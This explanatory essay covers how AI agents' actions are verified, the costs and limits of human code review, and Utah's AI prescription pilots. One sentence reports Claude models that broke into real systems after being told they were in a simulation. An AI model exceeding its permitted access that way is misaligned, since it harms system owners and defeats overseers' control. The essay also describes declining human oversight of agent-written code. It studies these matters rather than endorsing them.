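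If plans go out of date, the agent can choose one action at a time. It proposes several next actions, a verifier picks one, and the agent carries out only that one. There is still just one run, so the user has no extra runs to discard, but also no second attempt.

The risk of a mistake that nobody can undo grows with each irreversible step in a run. If a task has k such steps and the agent gets each right with probability q, it gets them all right with probability q^k, assuming independent errors. For 99% reliability over the whole run, the agent must be right 99% of the time if there is one irreversible step, but 99.95% of the time on each step if there are 20. Postponing or removing irreversible steps can therefore help more than a slightly better verifier.

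*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy et al., 2026) describes a small model trained to score a coding agent's next action. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model chooses among them. This happened at fewer than 4% of steps and raised the model MiniMax-M2.7's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 points, for 9% more computing cost. The gain is not much larger than the variation between repeated experiments, and the cost figure excludes the small model. Having MiniMax-M2.7 pick among three complete runs gained only 0.4 points and cost 3.5 times as much as a single run. Checking every step cost two to four times as much as a single run and was, on average, no more accurate than checking a few.

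In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) applied best-of-n selection to the individual actions of simulated household robots. At every step, the robot's model proposes 16 actions and a verifier judges each one five times. For example, the verifier rejected a proposal to pick up a sponge when the instruction was to move a sports object. This takes 96 model calls per step instead of one, but most can run at the same time, so a step takes eight seconds instead of three. A verifier without special training brought no improvement.

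Choosing among possible actions at each step can work about as well as choosing among whole runs. *Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on six benchmarks of web search, terminal work and programming. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 42.2 with a single run, 45.4 with the best of three actions chosen at each step, and 45.6 with the best of three whole runs. Adding a model trained to rewrite poor steps before the agent carried them out raised the average to 48.8. With a stronger agent, the rewriting model's gains on terminal work and programming were small.

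These experiments used environments that researchers could reset. Zou and colleagues also relied on resets for training, because they replayed alternative actions from the same starting point and recorded the results. Nobody can collect such data from a real supplier, because after sending one email they can't return to the moment before it and try another.

### How much can a rehearsal show?

When a task can't be attempted several times, a simulator can let an agent compare actions before taking one. For websites, the simulator is usually a language model that predicts how an action will change the page. In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026), GPT-4o proposes five actions at each step, a simulator describes the likely result of each, and GPT-4o picks one. Choosing among five actions without predictions raised the success rate from 13.9% to 21.8%, and adding predictions raised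 it to 28.5%. The predictions were often imprecise. A judge given a prediction and two real pages picked the page that the action had led to in 80.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

An agent that looks only one step ahead may not foresee that a purchase will cause trouble later. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that looking further ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of possible futures grows exponentially. With five options at each step, an agent simulates five actions to look one step ahead and 155 to look three steps ahead.

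The agent also needs the option of doing nothing. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* that earlier systems had to carry out one of their candidate actions even if all were bad. Their own agent proposes new actions when every simulated result scores poorly, but after a fixed number of rounds it carries out the highest-scoring action anyway. For a payment or a deletion, it would be safer to stop and ask a person.

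A perfect simulator isn't enough either. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact copy of their environment to practice in for game, navigation and robot control tasks. GPT-5's success rate rose from 47% to 48%, while GPT-4o's fell from 40% to 36%. Llama-4-Maverick used the copy in nearly every task and fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring agents to simulate before each action made the results worse still. Many agents kept replanning without making progress or misread the simulation's results. The web agent based on GPT-4o may have gained more because a fixed procedure made it compare five options, whereas these agents had to decide when and what to simulate.

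Simulators also introduce errors. Sun and colleagues warn that simulated search results can introduce fabricated evidence, and in the robot-arm experiments, considering more candidates sometimes led to choosing movements that looked good only because the simulator was wrong. A simulation may also not be isolated from the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models that were told they were in a simulation but broke into real systems, because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

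The table gives the success rates and extra work for each method.

| Method | Agent and tasks | Without | With | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaeian and colleagues, checked plan | GPT-5.4, function calls | 94% | 94% | Checking and revising one plan |
| Zou and colleagues, selected steps | MiniMax-M2.7, SWE-bench Verified | 75.5% | 77.2% | 9% higher cost |
| Zou and colleagues, selected steps | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.6% | 74.3% | 13% higher cost |
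| Singhi and colleagues, every step | Simulated robots, two benchmarks | 65% and 44% | 71% and 49% | 95 more model calls and 5 more seconds per step |
| Sun and colleagues, rewritten steps | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, six benchmarks | 42.2 | 48.8 | One judgment per step, plus rewriting |
| *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, simulated results | GPT-4o, websites | 13.9% | 28.5% | Four more proposals, five predictions and a ranking per step |
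| Shen and colleagues, simulated and revised actions | Two website benchmarks | 22.7% and 14.7% | 24.5% and 16.0% | A prediction and a judgment per candidate |
| Qian and colleagues, exact simulator | GPT-5, games, navigation and robot control | 47% | 48% | Simulated steps when the agent chooses |

### When does a review pay for itself?

If runs are disposable, the user can save money by making them one at a time and stopping at the first one the verifier accepts. If the agent is right half the time and the verifier accepts 90% of correct runs and 1% of wrong ones, the user needs about 2.2 runs on average, and 98.9% of accepted runs are correct by Iyengar's success formula. Always making eight runs would cost more than three times as much without raising that share. However, sequential runs take longer. If each run takes an hour, the user waits 2.2 hours on average, compared with one hour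 for eight parallel runs.

The average is higher when the agent can't do some of the tasks. In the earlier example with three equal groups of tasks, this verifier and a limit of four runs per task would mean about 235 runs for 100 tasks, 131 of them on the third that the agent can't do. The user would get 65 results, an average of 3.6 runs each.

Even at $4.60 per run, which is what CodeMonkeys spent on a whole issue, 2.2 runs would cost only about $10. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour and she needs half an hour to review a patch, each review costs $30. Half an hour is a reasonable guess, given METR's estimate of 26 minutes to bring a passing patch up to standard. Without a verifier, she would have to read two patches for each correct one, which would cost $60 plus about $9 for the runs. If she reads only the patches the verifier accepts, each correct patch costs about $41, so the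 verifier saves money even when a person still makes the final decision.

Whether she should read the accepted patches at all depends on the harm that a wrong one would do. Let r be the cost of a review, w the share of delivered runs that are wrong, and d the share of those that the reviewer catches. Ignoring the small cost of replacing a rejected patch, reviewing every delivery pays for itself if

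cost of a wrong delivery > r / (w × d)

With the verifier above, w is 1.1%. If the developer catches every error, her $30 review is worthwhile once a wrong patch costs more than about $2,730. A patch that overcharges 50 customers a day by $8 each would exceed that cost in a week.

| False-accept rate f | Runs until accepted | Wrong deliveries | Break-even error cost if the reviewer catches all errors | If she catches half |
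|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 10% | $300 | $600 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 1.1% | $2,730 | $5,460 |
| 0.1% | 2.2 | 0.11% | $27,000 | $54,000 |

When an error could cause a very large loss, hardly any verifier is accurate enough to replace human review. A $30 review of a $5 million transfer is worthwhile unless fewer than six in a million of the transfers the verifier accepts are wrong. To confirm a rate that low, the user would have to audit about 500,000 accepted transfers and find no errors.

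The price of a run doesn't appear in the break-even formula. If runs become ten times cheaper, 2.2 of them cost $1 instead of $10, but 1.1% of the deliveries are still wrong and the break-even point stays at $2,730.

Cheaper runs make a stricter verifier more affordable. Suppose a higher cutoff halves the share of correct runs accepted, to 45%, and reduces the false-accept rate to 0.1%. The first acceptance then takes 4.4 runs on average, which cost $20 at the old price and $2 at the new one, and the break-even point rises to about $13,500. This works only if the verifier's scores separate correct runs from wrong ones that well.

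Lower prices can also lead users to give agents tasks they rarely get right. An agent that succeeds once in 100 runs needs about 53 runs to get one result past the original verifier. At $4.60 per run, that costs $243, about twice the $120 cost of having a person do a two-hour task. At 46 cents per run, it costs only $24, but 52% of the accepted results would be wrong. Review would then pay for itself whenever an error costs more than $57. With a reviewer who catches every error, each correct result would take about 111 runs and 2.1 reviews, for a total of $114, only $6 less than having a person do the task.

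## What do people still review, and is it the hard-to-verify work?

On average, developers spend more time on human review now that agents write much of their code, even though software has better automatic checks than most office work. This suggests that such review persists even where work is easier to verify.

Harvard economists Chen and Stratton measured this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), using records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records cover each firm's code changes, calendars and Jira issues, which are tickets that describe a piece of work and count as resolved once the code is in use. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, partly because security and legal approval takes much longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared the change at a firm after adoption with the change at firms that adopted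 later or not at all. The difference measures the agents' effect if both groups would have changed by the same amount without them.

The November version of Chen and Stratton's paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes its results. After a firm adopted agents, its developers wrote 44% more lines of code and submitted 35.7% more pull requests, but resolved issues rose by only 13.7%, a borderline significant increase. Pull requests took 56.1% longer to go from submission to approval, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. The August version, which found smaller effects on code, also reports that a larger share of changes needed revision.

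The number of changes awaiting approval is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long each one waits. If changes arrive 1.357 times as often and wait 1.561 times as long, about 2.1 times as many are open at once. Some firms report a much larger increase. Josh King, chief technology officer of the AI firm &above, told LeadDev that the firm had gone from three or four open pull requests on a project to more than 20.

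Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labor fell by 22.7% and review labor rose by 43.4% as firms moved people towards review. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing.

This result shows that having a test suite and an AI reviewer has not so far been enough to reduce human review. It doesn't refute the claim about hard-to-verify work, because software may be harder to verify than it looks. Maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed a benchmark's tests, which supports that possibility.

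Woodruff thinks the reviewers are catching bad code. Many more pull requests come in, but only slightly more finished work goes out and bug reports per developer don't change significantly, so he attributes the difference to what reviewers send back. That is plausible, but developers may also be using more pull requests for each issue, or writing code that the firm didn't need. In a post on an early version of the study, Jellyfish suggests that firms spend some of the saved time on extra testing and on old problems in the code. Chen and Stratton checked whether issues had become bigger and found no sign of it.

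### What happened when one company reviewed less?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

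Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. After comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, He et al. attribute a factor of about 1.5 to AI and the rest of the rise to company-wide trends. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

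The company coped mostly by having people review a smaller share of the changes. The table shows the company's results next to the average effects at the 655 firms.

| Measure | 655 firms, after adopting agents | One company, early 2025 or before to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +35.7% | +109% per active developer |
| Speed of review | 56.1% longer to approval | AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging |
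| Comments per change | +38.6% | About 9% more on AI-written changes than on others |
| Changes with any human review | — | Fell from 89% to 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | — | Fell from 39% to 21% |
| Changes with an AI review | — | Rose from about 19% to 84% |
| Signs of failure | No significant change in bug reports per developer | Share of reverts slightly lower |

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, did not increase, though a wave of bad code should have produced more of them. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

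This is the best evidence that a firm can cut human review of code without immediate harm, but it is weak. A revert happens only when somebody notices a serious fault and chooses to remove the change instead of repairing it, so counting reverts misses unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues had no data on outages and conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. The company was also a favorable case, with many new projects and a strong push for AI.

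Earlier figures were less reassuring. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, a vendor, on more than 10,000 developers. In that data, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but their review times rose by 91% and they had 9% more bugs.

The two 2026 studies differ on how firms respond to the extra code. The typical firm in Chen and Stratton's data reads more, while the company in He and colleagues' study reads a smaller share. One likely reason is that the company's target was based on merged pull requests, regardless of how carefully anyone had read them. Firms that pay for an analytics service may also be more disciplined than most, as Woodruff points out.

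### Do reviewers read what they approve?

LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Review had slowed down for 38% and sped up for 25%. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in the finding that people can't keep up.

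In the same survey, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code the agents wrote. Self-review is a poor choice of verifier, since models gained least from checking their own answers in the experiments on 37 open models. But it mostly supplements human review, because 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code.

Much of that manual review is shallow. Of the respondents, 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

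Seventy-four percent always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags. This catches false alarms, but a person who looks only at flagged changes will miss the more serious mistake, a bad change that the AI reviewer accepts.

Review is also declining at organizations that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public pull request records from 224 of them. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without traceable AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for changes with traceable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes that gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among operators of agent fleets, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every type of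 change.

Trellis (2026) reports that its code output grew by 55% after it began using agents heavily, while review comments grew by 19%, so comments per unit of output fell by 23%. Requests for changes per pull request stayed flat. Trellis takes this as a sign that AI has not burdened its reviewers. The code may well have needed less correction, but the figures would look the same if reviewers had stopped reading closely.

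### How accurate is a human reviewer?

A human reviewer is also a verifier, with a true-accept rate t and a false-accept rate f. METR's maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches that their projects had previously merged, so t was 0.68 if all those patches were good. However, standards may have changed since the original merge. The study doesn't give a value for f because it had no independent record of which patches were bad.

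Agreement between reviewers, such as the 71% between experts in OpenAI's GDPval, gives another estimate. Suppose that each comparison has a right answer and that each expert finds it with probability a, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two experts agree 71% of the time and their errors are independent, each is right about 82% of the time. If they share some errors, as LLM judges do, each is right less often than that. Suppose half the documents in a batch are good. If an expert accepted 82% of the good documents and 18% of the bad ones, 82% of the accepted documents would be good. For a verifier that accepted 90% of the good documents and 10% of the bad ones, the figure would be 90%. Human review of documents may therefore be a fairly low standard for a verifier to meet, although these experts were comparing documents,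 not approving them for use.

When a person reviews work that a verifier has already accepted, she multiplies the odds that accepted work is good by the ratio of her acceptance rates for good and bad work. If an agent is right half the time and its tests pass 90% of good patches and 10% of bad ones (t = 0.9, f = 0.1), the odds that an accepted patch is good are 9 to 1. A reviewer who accepts 95% of the good patches and half of the bad ones multiplies these odds by 1.9, which raises precision from 90% to about 94%. This assumes that she catches faults that the tests miss. A reviewer who only confirms that the code passes its tests leaves precision at 90%.

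The same arithmetic helps explain why reverts stayed flat at He and colleagues' company. Suppose that 10% of submitted changes were faulty, that reviewers who wrote a comment caught half of the faults, and that silent approvals caught none. Review would then have caught about 20% of the faulty changes at the start and about 10% at the end. Faulty changes that got through review would have risen only from 8.1% to 9.0% of all submitted changes, an increase that could easily go undetected in a measure as coarse as reverts.

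The catch rates in this example are invented, and reviewers who approve without commenting may still have read carefully. But if the rates are roughly right, the company lost little when people commented less, because its old review process missed most faults anyway. If commenting reviewers had caught nearly every fault, the loss would have been about twice as large.

### Where does review continue despite good checks?

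People still review some work because an error would be expensive, even if the work is easy to check. Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that changes to payments, authorization rules or databases should go to an engineer who owns that area, regardless of who wrote the code. The shop's double charge is a payment fault, and it is easy to write a test that places an order and checks the total. The shop may still want a person to look at the patch, because a faulty patch can cost far more than a review.

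Defenders could amend their claim to say that people still review work when the automated check isn't good enough for the stakes. This fits Gill's rule and is more accurate than the original claim, but it makes "hard to verify" depend on how serious a mistake would be, so the same test could be good enough for the color of a button but too weak for a refund.

Responsibility is another reason for review. GitHub tells developers that they are responsible for any code they commit, including code generated by AI, and for understanding what it does. There is little agreement about who is accountable for work that no person has read. In a scenario from the LeadDev survey, one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% held the person who requested the change accountable for how it behaves, and 14% held the person who approved it accountable.

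The law can also require human oversight, however good the automated check is. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. The Act doesn't generally require a person to inspect every result, so an organization could meet this duty by monitoring the system and having a way to intervene.

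An exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a list, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exemptions for some police and border work. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

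Understanding a system is harder to separate from checking it. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. People get to know code partly by reading changes to it, so a firm that stops reading them may later have fewer people who can review the important ones. None of the studies measures how quickly that knowledge fades. The effect would not appear in bug counts until something broke that nobody knew how to fix.

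### Where does review stop despite weak checks?

Utah is letting AI prescribe medicine with less and less human review, although no program can test a prescription in the way that a script tests a patch. In October 2026 it approved a pilot by Nolla Health, whose AI issues new prescriptions for acne. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, physician review has three stages:

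1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

It takes weeks of use to learn whether a cream suits a patient, so the quickest check is a physician's opinion. If the claim about hard-to-verify work is right, physicians should keep reviewing the AI's choices. But Utah can relax review because the AI may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from a wrong choice. The early stages also show how often physicians disagree with the AI. If physicians found no errors among 500 patients, Utah could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.6%.

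Other pilots in the state set a pass mark. Legion's AI, for example, renews existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review the first 250 requests before they reach a pharmacy, and the AI passes if the physician agrees with it on more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after they reach a pharmacy, with a pass mark of 99%, and then the pilot moves to monthly random samples. The AI must hand a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human review.

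The first stage allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, so an AI that physicians disagreed with 3% of the time would still pass about one time in eight. That AI would almost never pass the second, longer stage, which allows at most nine in 1,000, so the second stage does most of the screening.

Agreement is also easier to reach when most requests are routine. If 99.5% of requests should be approved, a program that approved every one without reading it would usually pass both stages. Physicians therefore need to separately review the requests that should have been refused, and the rule that sends difficult patients to a clinician matters at least as much as the pass mark.

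Reviewing a random sample doesn't protect most patients. In a similar pilot by Doctronic, physicians review about 10% of renewals after the first stage, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a page by the law firm Dinsmore. A wrong renewal then has about a 90% chance of not being reviewed by a physician. Doctronic and the state learn from the sample how often errors happen, but a patient who receives a wrong renewal has to notice the error alone or rely on the pharmacist to catch it.

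The pilots keep a person responsible after review has mostly stopped. Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician will remain the named prescriber when the AI decides on its own, and that the company has accepted liability for itself and its physicians. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and waives only specified rules. Patients who are physically harmed can still take legal action under any law it doesn't waive. Firms want a person's name on the work so that someone is responsible for it, but that person can be responsible without reading each result.

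Software teams also sometimes stop reviewing changes for reasons other than having a strong automated check. CodeRabbit releases most of its low-risk changes without human review. It tracks the defects that each engineer introduces, and if someone releases risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews that engineer's work until the record improves. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. Review there seems to have declined because there was too much to read, and the results don't suggest that the company had sorted the changes by how well its tests covered them.

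Some practice fits the original claim that people still review the work that is hard to verify. METR's researchers still score designs for new evaluations themselves, and nobody has a program that could do it for them. But cost, law and the volume of work also affect what people review, and often lead them to review different work than they would if they chose only by how hard it is to verify.

### What is left for people to do?

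If a verifier checks the agent's work, people still have to specify what it checks. At the shop, someone has to decide whether two parcels should incur one shipping charge or two, and write a test for it. A mistake in either step affects every run, so reviewing a short test can prevent more harm than reviewing one of the many patches it will check.

People also handle the tasks on which the system abstains. They start with little preparation because they may not have read any of the agent's recent changes to the same code.

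The third job is auditing, in which a person reads a random sample of the results the verifier accepted and counts the errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n results is (1 − e)^n. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/e, so 300 results without an error show at least 99% precision with 95% confidence. Showing 99.9% takes about 3,000 error-free results.

Any error that the auditor finds makes the required sample larger.

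| Errors found | Sample needed to show a rate below 1% | Sample needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

The auditor has to choose the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps reading until the results look good will eventually get a good result by luck. The figures also assume that the auditor notices every error. An auditor who misses half of them needs twice the sample, so auditors should read more slowly and carefully than they would in everyday review.

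At $30 per review, checking 300 results costs $9,000 and checking 3,000 costs $90,000. The company in the study by He and colleagues produced about 7,000 pull requests in an average month, so 300 reviews would cover about 4% of one month's output and 3,000 would cover 43%. A small firm that accepts 20 patches a month needs 15 months to collect 300, and by then it will probably be using a different model. It therefore can't establish how reliable its own verifier is before the result goes out of date. It has to rely on evidence from others who use the same tools on similar code, or keep reading the patches that could do serious damage.

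An audit can also give risky work more attention. The shop could read every patch that affects payments and one in 20 of the rest, then report the error rate for each group. In a single average, hundreds of harmless layout changes would hide a high error rate on payments.

### Will people stop reading code line by line?

Gill thinks people have, in practice, already stopped reading everything closely. Among the LeadDev respondents, 67% said pull requests had grown, and he says people skim because they can't read all of it and still do the rest of their jobs. In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Appajodu and Boyapati describe the same pressure at Salesforce, where code volume rose by about 30% and changes regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviewers there could no longer understand a change by going through it file by file.

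Faster review is also worth a lot of money. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, writing and testing code takes roughly 25–35% of the work in software production, and the rest goes to review, requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation. If the share is 30% and everything else stays the same, even instant coding would raise output by only 43%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by 30%, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*. They expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks in the later stages too.

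In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% over the five years to 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but the difference is large enough that companies will look for ways to review faster.

Others think the same facts make human review more valuable. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls it the most leveraged skill in software, because the hard part has moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. King says review is now about half of a developer's job, and that developers should think of themselves as evaluators of code. Osmani adds that needs differ widely, and that a lone developer whose program has no users can skip checks that a team with a ten-year-old application can't.

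The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gill still wants an engineer to read changes to payments, and King's firm has rebuilt its testing as well as its reviewing. They disagree mainly about whether automated checks can catch enough of the faults in ordinary changes, which are neither trivial nor dangerous. The LeadDev survey suggests that most organizations have no settled method for handling these changes. Only 14% of respondents reported clear and consistent standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

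Woodruff worries that companies will make review look faster without making it better. Approval times fall whether a company keeps changes small and improves its tests, or lets a model approve another model's work and rewards quick merging. Companies could eventually tell the difference from the number of defects that reach users, but only 22% of respondents said their organizations track it.
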